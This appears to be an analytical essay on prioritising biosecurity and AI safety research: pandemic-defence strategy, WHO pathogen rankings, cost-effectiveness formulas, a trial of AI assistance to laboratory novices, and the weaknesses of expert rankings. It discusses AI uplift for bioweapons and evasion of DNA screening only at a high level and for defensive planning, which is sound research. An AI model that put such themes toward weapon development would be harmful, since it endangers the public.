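The Apollo update is less helpful as a guide to spending. AI is sixteenth because it was added last, and the Commission dropped nothing to make room for it. The update also doesn't rank the six areas of investment under the new heading, which range from disease forecasting to tracing the laboratory behind an attack.

### Natural outbreaks or engineered ones?

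Practitioners disagree about all of this. For 80,000 Hours, Franz and Alexanian interviewed government officials, grantmakers and researchers about mistakes they see in the field, and published 14 anonymous answers. Even these experienced people hold very different views, but the answers can't show which views are most common, because the editors picked people they considered trustworthy.

Several of the experts argue for starting with ordinary outbreaks. One says that nature can still do more with pathogens than people can, that states have struggled to develop biological weapons, and that most countries and terrorist groups have no use for them. Another points out that the systems that respond to small outbreaks will also have to respond to the worst one, and that a large outbreak is most likely to start as a small one that wasn't controlled. A third says governments rarely pay for tools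 that may never be used. Regular use also reveals faults in tools that may otherwise fail when they are needed.

Those who start with engineered threats reply that the past is a poor guide. Esvelt notes that animal viruses don't start pandemics in several airports at once, but an attacker could. One interviewed expert compares today's reliance on precedent to pre-1945 estimates of bomb damage, which assumed conventional explosives. Another points out that the Soviet Union developed smallpox as a weapon, despite the claim that no country would use a contagious weapon for fear of harming its own people. A third is "witheringly sceptical" of gradual improvements such as hiring more doctors, and wants measures that eliminate whole parts of the threat.

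The historical record is good evidence of how often natural outbreaks happen, but much weaker evidence of what a small group will be able to do in five years. One expert dismissed the idea that ChatGPT could turn people into weapon-makers, arguing that learning the steps is a small part of months or years of laboratory work. The AI companies' own assessments have since become less reassuring. Teran reports that in April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both judged that their newest models could give meaningful help to people with some technical background, though not the equivalent of an expert's help with a novel catastrophic weapon. The expert's argument may still hold, but it now needs regular testing.

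A funder doesn't have to settle this argument to support much of the research, because respirators, cleaner air and sewage monitoring help against both kinds of outbreak. The argument does matter when deciding whether to fund the search for new viruses in animals. The World Health Organization's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024) includes the discovery of new pathogens among the research actions it recommends for all families. Esvelt wants governments to stop funding efforts to identify viruses that could cause pandemics. He expects such work to kill a hundred times as many people as it saves, because most animal viruses will never reach humans, while a published list would be available to anyone. One interviewed expert leans towards Esvelt's side but thinks its supporters tend to reach their conclusion first and seldom weigh the benefits seriously.

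### Families of pathogens or defences against anything?

Research on vaccines and treatments has to start with particular pathogens, and WHO has developed a method for choosing them. From late 2022, more than 200 scientists reviewed 1,652 pathogens in 28 viral families and one group of bacteria. WHO set up an expert group for each family, and another for the bacteria, and each group worked through these steps:

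1. It removed pathogens with little or no potential to cause an epidemic.
2. Its members answered a Delphi questionnaire about each remaining pathogen.
3. They rated the risk of each pathogen from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), or said there was too little data. They took into account how it spreads, how severe the disease is, and whether vaccines or treatments exist.
4. They recommended some as priority pathogens, which could already cause an international emergency, and some as prototypes, which can serve as models for research on their relatives.

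An advisory committee compared the results in May 2024 and gave each family a rating. These examples show how it reasoned.

| Family | Risk | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Coronaviruses | High | Known to cause pandemics, and the family contains several threats |
| Retroviruses, including HIV | Medium | Can jump between species and there is no vaccine, but antiviral drugs work |
| Rhabdoviruses | Low | Severe disease, but relatively poor at spreading |
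| The family that includes rotaviruses | Low | Most people in the world have some immunity |

WHO still wants basic research on every family, including those it rated low. It compares focusing on well-studied pathogens to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where one can see. The next pandemic may come from a virus that few people have studied, and research on prototypes is meant to extend knowledge to such viruses. Malik Peiris, a virologist in the coronavirus group, says in Scientific American's *These Pathogens Could Spark the Next Pandemic, Scientists Warn* that before COVID-19 there was no human vaccine for any coronavirus. A vaccine for one member of a family helps scientists develop vaccines for the others, and many antiviral drugs work across a whole group.

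The choice of research programmes doesn't follow the ratings exactly. In April 2026, WHO's *R&D roadmaps for pathogen families to reduce uncertainty about the next pandemic* announced research plans for ten viral families and the bacteria. The research networks behind the plans cover one family that the committee rated low, as part of a larger group of related viruses. They don't cover the influenza family, which the committee rated high, perhaps because influenza already has large research programmes.

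The rival approach is to build defences that don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Snyder-Beattie argues that a creative attacker has too many options to prepare for each one. But a pathogen has to enter the body before it can do harm, as *The four pillars* points out, so barriers and clean air should work against any pathogen. Swett and Patel, in *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, criticise the American medical countermeasures programme for tying some of its resources mainly to pharmaceuticals. Several experts in 80,000 Hours' *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?* said that better protective equipment was severely neglected and complained that existing equipment often fits badly.

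How to rank pathogens depends partly on the source of the threat. WHO rates a pathogen family lower if a vaccine exists or most people are immune, which makes sense for natural outbreaks, but someone planning an attack could look for gaps in those protections. WHO's list does extend beyond natural threats, since it includes smallpox, which no longer circulates. But a list of known pathogens can't cover everything an attacker might try.

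Supporters of the family approach can answer that vaccines have already been shown to work. The expert who disliked gradual improvements thought vaccines were the main thing that saved lives from COVID-19. Far-UVC had no comparable record when Esvelt wrote, because nobody had tested whether it reduces transmission in human populations.

The two approaches also depend on each other. Respirators can keep essential workers at their jobs during the months before a vaccine is ready, and research on virus families can shorten that wait. Since medical research already gets most of the money, the next grant would probably do more good if it funded protective equipment and clean air.

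### Prevention or resilience?

Prevention stops a disaster from starting, while resilience limits the damage once it has. The case for prevention is that it is quick and fairly cheap. Esvelt estimates that secure, universal DNA screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. He also thinks threats of punishment won't deter people who want mass death for its own sake, so until defences are ready, the only protection is to deny them the means. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours adds that people looking for a perfect solution dismiss any safeguard that someone could get around, even though raising the barriers can still do a lot of good.

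Prevention has a weakness, which is that it has to keep working. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense notes that companies can't oversee the use of open-source models, and it doubts that any single measure can close the gaps. Resilience also helps against natural outbreaks, which DNA screening can't stop. Some resilience measures may pay for themselves. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infectious diseases cost the American economy about $300 billion in 2017, so employers might install air-cleaning technology just to reduce sick leave. This would get around governments' reluctance to pay for things they may never use, but it wouldn't help fund stockpiled respirators.

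For deliberate attacks, prevention and resilience are each worth less when the other works well. Expected harm is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. If it starts at 100 units, resilience that halves the damage removes 50. If prevention has already halved the chance, the same resilience removes only 25. The case for spending on resilience therefore gets stronger as confidence in prevention falls.

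Coefficient Giving's call includes a study of how quickly open-weight models are catching up in specific biological weapons capabilities, which would help with this choice. If they are years behind, safeguards at a few companies provide a useful delay. Bengio and colleagues' general estimate of 3 to 12 months suggests a much shorter delay, though the gap in biology could be different. DNA screening would keep more of its value even if the gap were short, because a design from an AI model is harmless until someone can turn it into physical material.

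## How is the value of a research question calculated?

Answering a research question can solve part of a problem, such as how to oversee advanced AI systems reliably, or help someone choose better between actions already open to them. Funders can estimate the first kind of benefit with a formula that combines importance, tractability and neglectedness, and the second with a method from decision theory called value of information. Both methods depend on guesses, so it helps to know which guesses affect the result most.

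### A formula whose units cancel

A funder wants to know how much good an extra dollar would do. That is hard to guess directly, so 80,000 Hours splits it into parts that are easier to estimate. According to a wiki entry by Pablo (2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute developed this version in late 2014. It gives the three familiar criteria exact units:

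- Importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in funding
- Neglectedness = % increase in funding / extra dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar. "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in funding" each appear in one numerator and one denominator, so they cancel.

People usually estimate tractability by asking how much of a problem's damage a doubling of funding would remove. As a rough guide, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling the resources might remove 10–100% of the damage where progress is easy, and only 1% where it is slow. Neglectedness then determines how much a given sum increases a field's funding in percentage terms. A million dollars doubles the funding of a field that has $1 million, but adds only 0.1% to one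 that has $1 billion.

Defining tractability and neglectedness in exact units prevents the common mistake of counting a field's small size twice. If "tractable" just means that a dollar achieves a lot, a small field scores well on both tractability and neglectedness because it is small.

### Why returns to research might be logarithmic

So far this is true by definition, but it becomes a prediction if we assume that tractability stays roughly constant as a field grows. Each doubling of resources then solves a similar share of the problem, so going from $1 million to $2 million achieves about as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. This pattern is called logarithmic returns.

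In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that research fields tend to have logarithmic returns. For example, a field might have ten questions that cost about $100,000 each to answer, ten that cost $1 million and ten that cost $10 million, with the harder questions no more valuable on average than the easy ones. If researchers start with the cheapest, the first ten cost $1 million in total, the next ten $10 million and the last ten $100 million. Each batch does about the same amount of good but costs ten times as much as the one before.

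The argument requires the difficulty of the questions to vary by several orders of magnitude and to have little connection with their benefits. It also requires that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. Researchers don't have to know in advance which questions are easy, because if they work on all of them equally, they will still answer the easy ones first. Cotton-Barratt checked this with a simple model of 200 problems, each 5% harder than the last. Doubling the resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.9, compared with 2 for exactly logarithmic returns. With only 100 problems, the factor was 1.4, because researchers were running out of problems to spread their effort over.

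Some historical evidence also fits logarithmic returns. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States follow a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt accepts that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the only reason. These examples come from large, established fields, so they are weak evidence about returns in AI safety or far-UVC light research, which have much shorter records.

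For a single question, logarithmic returns can result simply from not knowing how much work the answer will take. Suppose we know only that it will take between one and a thousand times the resources already spent, with each tenfold step equally likely. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the next doubling has about a 10% chance of success. If the range is a millionfold, the chance is about 5%. A tractability estimate of 10% may therefore reflect the estimator's uncertainty much more than the problem itself.

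*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* concludes from this that the tractability of two problems rarely differs by more than a factor of 100. If doubling the resources spent on a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it, a problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or a thousand times the resources, for the same chance. Few solvable problems are that hard. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved after a single doubling, and such problems rarely stay open for long. Importance can vary far more than tractability, so funding a much less important problem because it is easier requires good evidence that it is easier. The essay makes an exception for problems that nobody knows how to begin, such as teleportation.

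Researchers can estimate tractability from data when a field has a long record. Cotton-Barratt gives a simplified example in which funding for medical research grows by 3% a year and the research adds six months of healthy life expectancy every decade. Each 3% increase then adds about 0.6 months, so doubling the funding would add roughly 14 months. Nobody can do the same calculation for research on engineered pandemics or loss of control of AI, because there is no yearly count of disasters that the research prevented.

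The calculation also has to account for what would happen without the grant. If another funder would pay for the same study in three years, the grant provides the answer three years sooner, and its value is whatever people can do with the answer in those three years.

### Two agendas compared

An invented example shows how the formula works. Agenda A addresses a more important problem than agenda B, but B is more tractable and has much less funding. The last column shows what would happen if B already had as much funding as A.

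| | Agenda A | Agenda B | B with A's funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done if solved | 1,000 units | 300 units | 300 units |
| Share solved by each doubling | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Good done by each doubling | 50 units | 30 units | 30 units |
| Current funding | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| Doublings from an extra $1 million | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Good done by the extra $1 million | 6.9 units | 30 units | 4.1 units |

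An extra $1 million raises A's funding from $10 million to $11 million. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of 11/10, or about 0.14, so at 50 units per doubling the money does about 6.9 units of good. The same sum doubles B's funding and does 30 units of good. That is more than four times as much as in A, even though B's problem matters less than a third as much.

Nearly all of that advantage comes from B's low funding. If B already had $10 million, it would gain only 4.1 units, less than A. B's advantage disappears once its funding reaches about $6 million, which matters when dividing a larger budget.

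The answer also depends on how we measure current funding. 80,000 Hours counts what people spend on a problem each year, while Cotton-Barratt's argument is about everything spent so far. Suppose A has received $10 million in total, while B has received $1 million a year for a decade. B's total is then also $10 million, so if we measure by total spending, B belongs in the last column and A ranks higher.

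### Objections to the formula

Returns can rise before they fall. A commenter on the 100x essay gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines when the disease first appeared. Raising funding from $1 million to $2 million would have made no noticeable difference, because neither sum could pay to vaccinate billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. 80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm across a whole problem, and that rising returns are more likely inside a single organisation. Cotton-Barratt accepts that his law can fail early in a field's life. He cites a study in which the number of leading researchers grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but in young fields grew with its square root, which also slows down, though more gently.

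This reply works for an agenda made up of many small questions, but not for a project with a known minimum cost, such as a clinical trial. If agenda B needed at least $5 million to achieve anything, its second million would be worth 30 units only if other funders were ready to supply the rest.

Neglect can also be a sign that a problem is hopeless. 80,000 Hours concedes that neglect is a good sign only when others have bad reasons for staying away. Its example is ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health. Few research institutes work on the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think the problem is too hard. Another commenter on the 100x essay looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors, but gave up because there was no organisation to fund.

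The best response is to find out why others have neglected the question. If AI companies ignore it because the answer wouldn't make them money, or governments ignore it because the people who would benefit haven't been born yet, the neglect is only weak evidence that the question is hard. If several capable teams tried and gave up, that is strong evidence, and the tractability estimate should fall. In the worked example, B still beats A as long as a doubling solves at least 2.3% of its problem. To prefer A, a funder who suspects that B is hopeless would therefore have to believe that the 10% estimate is more than four times too high.

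Another objection is that the three factors aren't independent. Part of the dependence is mathematical, because tractability measures progress against a proportional increase in funding and so depends on how much funding there already is. It stays constant only if returns are logarithmic. Clearing a pile of rubbish, by contrast, costs about the same per load however much anyone has already spent, so neglectedness is irrelevant. Stockpiling respirators is closer to this kind of work than to research. Pablo describes an alternative that merges tractability and neglectedness into one factor, the share of the problem solved per extra dollar.

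Uncertainty about importance is often correlated with uncertainty about tractability, so multiplying the average of each can give the wrong value. Suppose a funder thinks two accounts of an AI danger are equally likely. In the first, solving the problem would be worth 1,000 units, but doubling the resources spent on it would solve only 1%. In the second, solving it would be worth 100 units, and a doubling would solve 19%. The average importance is 550 units and the average tractability is 10%, which suggests that a doubling is worth 55 units. But a doubling is worth 10 units under the first account and 19 under the second, so the correct average is 14.5. Averaging first overstates the value almost fourfold. Multiplying within each account and then averaging the results avoids this error and is easy to do, but forms with one box for each factor don't prompt people to do it, and neither do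 surveys that multiply experts' average scores.

The last objection, that multiplying guesses also multiplies their errors, is the hardest to answer. If each of the three estimates is typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are unrelated, the product is typically wrong by a factor of nearly seven, and the ratio between two such products by a factor of about 15. That error would be much larger than B's lead over A, which is only a little more than four to one.

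80,000 Hours allows for this in its scoring. It uses a logarithmic scale on which every two points mean a tenfold difference. It is reasonably confident that one problem is more pressing than another only when their scores differ by at least four points, a hundredfold difference, and it treats a gap of three points or less as a close call. B leads A by about 1.3 points, so the example is a close call by this standard.

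Scores also depend on how broadly each problem is defined. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an unusually promising part of it, and people can raise a favourite cause's score by defining it narrowly. This matters a good deal for research questions, which are usually much narrower than the problems they belong to. Comparisons are fairest between items of similar breadth.

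80,000 Hours replies that the gaps between problems are often enormous. It puts annual spending at about $300 billion on global health and under $100 million on factory farming, a difference too large for any plausible error to erase. Writing down the assumptions also lets others find the weak ones, which is difficult with an unexplained hunch. These are good reasons to use the formula to discard weak options, but they give much less support for using it to choose between the best few, where the gaps are smaller and most disagreements arise.

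### What a study is worth to a decision

Value of information is the expected gain from making a decision after learning something rather than before. It equals the payoff of the best action after each possible result of a study, averaged over the results, minus the payoff of the best action available now.

For example, Aharony (2026) asks in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* whether biological AI models, which learn from proteins, genomes and cells rather than text, can learn to design dangerous viruses from data on distantly related organisms. If they can, restricting viral datasets would achieve little.

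A hypothetical government can afford to restrict viral data or improve DNA screening, but not both. It thinks there is a 40% chance that the ability depends on viral data. The payoffs below are invented.

| | Ability depends on viral data (40%) | Ability transfers from other organisms (60%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1: restrict viral data | 100 | 20 | 52 |
| Action 2: improve DNA screening | 50 | 60 | 56 |

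Without further research, the government should improve screening, for an expected payoff of 56. If it could learn the truth first, it would restrict data in the 40% of cases where that yields 100, and improve screening in the 60% where that yields 60. This would raise the expected payoff to 76, so perfect information is worth 20 units, which is the most any study of this question can be worth to this decision.

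Real studies make mistakes. Suppose one gives the right answer 80% of the time whichever answer is true, and the government follows it. In 100 such cases, things would go as follows:

- In 32, the study correctly blames viral data, and restricting it pays 100.
- In 8, it wrongly clears viral data, and screening pays 50.
- In 48, it correctly clears viral data, and screening pays 60.
- In 12, it wrongly blames viral data, and restricting it pays only 20.

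The average is 67.2, so the study is worth 11.2 units. Because it is wrong a fifth of the time, it is worth just over half as much as perfect information.

A study that can't change the choice has no value for the decision. In this example, restricting data is the better action only if the chance that viral data is responsible is above about 44%. A study that is right just 54% of the time couldn't raise the government's estimate above that threshold, so the government would choose screening whatever the result. Even a flawless study would have no value if the first column gave screening 110 instead of 50, because screening would then be the better action in both cases.

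Information is worth most when a decision is close. The government's initial estimate of 40% is near the tipping point of 44%. If it had started at 10%, even perfect information would have been worth only 5 units. Funders therefore have to consider how close someone is to changing course, as well as how interesting the unanswered question is to scientists.

These calculations leave out the cost of the study and any harm from waiting for its result. A result worth 11.2 units is no use if it arrives after the government has spent the money. The calculations also cover only one decision, while a good result may help many people over many years. 80,000 Hours suggests counting such benefits under importance. It adds that starting work on a problem nobody has studied can be valuable because the problem may turn out to be easier than people thought.

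### Would facts about biological AI change strategy?

Aharony's case for more research on biological AI models rests largely on the value of information. She thinks different answers to a few basic questions would call for different biosecurity strategies, and that researchers could test several of these questions now. Besides the question about viral data, she asks how far a design can stray from known sequences to evade DNA screening and still work. She also asks how much training data it takes before new abilities appear, and whether general-purpose AI will eventually be able to reason over raw genomes.

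Researchers have done little direct measurement of what these biological models can do. Aharony reports that Epoch AI, a research group, lists more than a thousand of them, and that RAND Europe is building a risk observatory based on literature reviews. But a catalogue can't show what a model makes possible. Size is also a poor guide, because larger models don't consistently do better than smaller ones. In one direct test she cites, researchers used the genome model Evo 2 to design 285 viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 worked.

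Her questions about viral data and screening look the most useful, because the answers would help officials choose between actions they are already considering, and a laboratory could make progress on both with harmless stand-ins for dangerous viruses. Answering the question about general-purpose AI would redirect more money, since specialised safety work might add little if general systems replace specialised ones. But no experiment on today's models could settle that question reliably. Such an experiment would resemble the study that is right 54% of the time, and the cheapest way to learn the answer may be to watch what new systems can do.

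Aharony says she is unsure how much work is needed. One experiment might show there is no gap to fill, a few researchers might fill it in a year, or it might need a whole new subfield. That is a good reason to fund the first few experiments and then decide on the rest, rather than found an institute straight away. She also raises the more basic doubt that better designs may not matter much if laboratory work remains the main obstacle.

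### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on that obstacle in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked through laboratory tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, without being taught the techniques or told which materials to use.

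The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that carries a gene for a fluorescent protein. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the sequence. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference could be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

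The trial was much less informative than its designers had hoped, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. Suppose someone initially thought AI was equally likely to double the odds or to do nothing. A trial like this would find no significant difference 64% of the time if AI doubles the odds and about 95% of the time if it does nothing, so the null result should lower that person's belief in a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The same result from a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling would have lowered it to about 10%.

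Whether a fall from 50% to 40% matters depends on the decision. It would change the choice in the government example, where the tipping point is 44%. But filters on AI models cost little compared with an engineered pandemic, so a cautious company would want them even if the chance of a real effect were well below 40%. The headline result would not change that company's decision. The trial does not prove that the models were harmless, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

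The trial was more informative about how hard the work is. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Both predictions were too high, the second by a factor of about five. They had also expected AI to a little more than double the completion rate, which the trial did not rule out. Anyone who feared AI-assisted novices because they expected a large share to succeed within two months should have become less worried.

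The smaller findings are more useful for planning the next study. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, so AI may have helped people get further without helping them finish. In the DNA task, the models' suggestions often included wrong sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the AI more didn't do better at growing cells, which doesn't fit the simple view that more access means more danger.

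Repeating the trial with the same design and newer models would have some value, since the tools have changed since it ended in August 2025. But if completion rates stayed near 5%, the repeat would also lack statistical power. Better options include giving participants more time, making progress through the steps the main outcome, or recruiting people with some laboratory training. Recruiting trained people is probably the most valuable option, because they are better able to spot a wrong answer and because the leading AI companies said in April 2026 that their newest models could meaningfully help this group.

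*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had called for studies with clear controls and realistic conditions, and for a shift in attention from general chatbots to models built for biology. The trial met the first request but not the second. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that combining AI agents with biological tools may create abilities that don't appear when either is tested alone. The forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier AI, also helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design. Studying agents and tools together would fill a gap left by both Hong's method and Aharony's first experiments.

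The trial also affects how much Aharony's questions are worth. If about 95% of beginners fail in the laboratory with or without AI, better virus designs won't help them much. A trained biologist or a state weapons programme can already do the laboratory work, so for them the quality of the design could decide the outcome. A funder therefore has to decide which attacker to plan for before valuing either line of research.

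## How reliable are expert rankings of research topics?

A ranking exercise collects experts' guesses about how valuable each topic is and averages them. Averaging cancels individual mistakes if the panel is large and its members err in different directions, but it can't remove a mistake that most of them share. The main rankings in AI safety and biosecurity come from small panels, and the members often work on the topics they rate. These rankings can help separate strong topics from weak ones, but the order near the top sometimes depends on one person's ratings.

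### How much one answer can change

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 topics in technical AI safety and security, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the fields they knew, then rated their agreement with two statements about each topic, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first was that solving the topic's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. A topic's importance is its average rating on the first statement, its tractability is its average on the second, and its "promise score" is the product of the two, with a maximum of 25.

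The 53 respondents supplied 546 assessments, or about five per topic. The top-ranked topic, with a score of 21.25, was predicting which new abilities appear as models get larger. Only three people rated its importance, and all gave it 5. If one of them had given it 4, the topic would have ranked third. The table shows how the same change would affect three other topics.

| Topic | Importance ratings | Published score and rank | If one importance rating fell by a point |
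|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 3 | 21.25 (1st) | 19.83 (3rd) |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3 | 20.22 (2nd) | 18.78 (5th) |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 19.70 (4th) | 19.23 (4th) |
| Finding hidden abilities in models | 16 | 18.59 (6th) | 18.33 (7th) |

The last two topics scored lower than the first two, but more people rated them, and respondents agreed unusually closely about both. A cautious funder could reasonably prefer either to the top-ranked topic.

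A different handful of experts would also have produced different averages. Even if ratings varied as little as they did for monitoring AI agents, one of the five topics on which respondents agreed most, a promise score near the top would typically be off by about 2 points with four ratings on each question. The gap between two such scores would typically be off by about 3. First and tenth place are only 3.25 points apart, so the order within the top ten means very little. Random variation of this size is unlikely to explain the much larger gap between the top and the bottom, where four topics in the theory of deep learning scored between 4.7 and 8.9.

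When experts disagree sharply, their average rating can also fail to reflect either side's view. Twelve people rated the importance of building AI systems whose safety engineers can verify mathematically. The published average of 3.92 and variance of 2.63 (a measure of spread) are only possible if seven or eight of them gave it 5 while three or four gave it 1 or 2. The topic came 45th overall, partly because respondents were just as divided about its tractability. Someone who agreed with the majority would rank it far higher, while someone who agreed with the minority would drop it.

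O'Brien and colleagues say that their fifteen most promising topics all averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two averaged less than that on tractability. Safety in multi-agent interactions averaged 3.86, and understanding how language models reason averaged 3.5. Applying the rule to the full results still gives fifteen topics, but two of them are missing from the published list. These are transparency and communication protocols, which ranked 16th, and pluralistic value alignment (fitting AI to people whose values differ), which ranked 19th.

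### What the promise score measures

The survey defines tractability by what an extra $10 million would achieve, which suits funders because it already accounts for neglectedness. But this definition disadvantages projects that need more money or time. Access control for AI systems had one of the highest average scores for importance, 4.75, but ranked 44th because it averaged only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues list such topics separately as candidates for larger and longer programmes, which would suit a government better than a small foundation.

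The importance question is weaker, because respondents rate how strongly they agree that a solution would pass a threshold, not how much harm the work would prevent. A topic that might prevent an accident with 200 deaths and one that might prevent human extinction could both earn a 5. The highest promise score is only about four and a half times the lowest, but the real value of research topics may differ by factors of a hundred or more. The survey is therefore a better guide to which topics experts consider worthwhile than to how much better one topic is than another.

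### A scale on which one 5 equals ten 4s

*AI Security Priorities* tries to allow for very large differences in value between projects. A team from the AI security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND began with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects, which grew to 68. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of the projects from 1 to 5. The team then converted these ratings to –10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions the participants had seen beside each number, and averaged the results.

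Seven other experts rated how much effort each project would take, and researchers counted the serious efforts already under way. The team combined the three figures as follows:

Cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last part of the formula divides a project's value equally among everyone working on it, including the newcomer. If all the efforts are about the same size, this comes close to the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt expects from research.

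A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first for importance, while an online hub of security guidance and training materials ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the denominator of the cost-effectiveness formula, which is effort multiplied by crowding.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Implied effort × crowding |
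|---|---|---|---|
| Resource hub | 8.75 | 2.29 | 3.8 |
| Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 | 14 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | 39 |
| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 | about 260 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | about 2,100 |

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and confidential computing uses secure hardware to protect a model's data while the model runs. The last figure is rough because the published cost-effectiveness score has few digits.

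Importance varies by a factor of about five across the table, but the implied effort and crowding vary by a factor of several hundred. The cost-effectiveness ranking therefore mostly reflects how easy and uncrowded the projects are. *AI Security Priorities* states that the count of existing efforts had the least influence of the three factors, which suggests that the ranking depends mostly on how much effort each project requires.

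Ranking by ease is reasonable for someone with a small budget. A hub might cost little and help many people. But once it exists, there may be nothing more to fund, and it can't replace a policy on the theft of AI models. A government with a large budget needs to know how much good each project could do in total as well as its return on the first dollar. Auditing protocols do well on both measures, so they look better than either winner for most purposes. Readers could easily miss this, because auditing had the second-highest score for cost-effectiveness but was left off the published top ten, as it was already on the list of the most important priorities.

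The hub's first place also depends on one person's rating. Twelve people rated the hub, and only one set of ratings fits its published mean and standard deviation: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. The 5 counts as 100 and supplies nearly all of the hub's importance score. If that person had chosen 4, importance would have fallen from 8.75 to 1.25 and cost-effectiveness from 2.29 to about 0.33, which would have moved the hub from first place to outside the top ten.

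The conversion also decided which topic ranked first for importance. The deterrence strategy scored 46.89, just ahead of the sharing of government intelligence with AI companies at 46.75. The same kind of reconstruction shows that nine people rated deterrence, of whom four gave it 5 and three gave it 3 or less. Twelve people rated intelligence sharing, of whom five gave it 5 and only one gave it 3 or less. On the original scale, intelligence sharing would have ranked first, by about 4.3 to 4.0.

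There is a good argument for giving one enthusiast so much weight. If each of the twelve raters is equally likely to be right about the hub, and one of them thinks it is worth 100, then its expected value is close to 9. Ordinary averages of 1-to-5 ratings would lose this information. But the argument assumes that the rater gave the hub a 5 because of something they knew about it, when they might have read the scale generously or answered in a hurry. With only one such rating, nobody can tell which, so it makes sense to ask that person for their reasons before funding anything.

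The project team acknowledges that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings, and uses shades of colour to show disagreement between experts because standard deviations on the converted scale are hard to interpret. Recalculating every rank with each participant left out in turn would have been a more useful addition. It would have shown a range of possible ranks for the hub, so the hub's lead would have misled fewer people.

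### Experts who rate their own fields

O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting people who had written the key papers on each topic. The respondents therefore understood the work, but many were judging whether their own subject deserved $10 million. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one topic 4 or higher on both questions. The organisers read this as a strong sign of opportunity, though one would also expect it from people who have chosen to spend their careers on these topics.

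Respondents chose their fields, so different topics also had different judges. All the multi-agent topics finished in the top 30, but at most seven people rated each one, and they were probably much the same seven each time. The survey can't show whether multi-agent safety is unusually promising or whether these people give higher marks than the specialists in other fields.

Some exercises correct for people who give high scores to everything. In *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017) asked 27 participants to score 70 issues from 1 to 1,000. They then subtracted each person's average from their scores and divided by the standard deviation, so that someone who scores every issue between 700 and 900 has no more influence than someone who uses the whole scale. This works because everybody scored the same list. It would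 fail in O'Brien's survey, because subtracting a specialist's average would remove any evidence that their whole field was better than others. Having all respondents rate a few common topics as well as their own would fix this.

Topics can also go unranked because too few people rate them. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 of the 105 topics because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability. These included every topic in fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Critch had given accountability one of his highest scores for helpfulness, and one of the four accountability topics was how to prevent AI from concentrating power. A funder who sees only the ranking could easily assume the missing topics had scored low.

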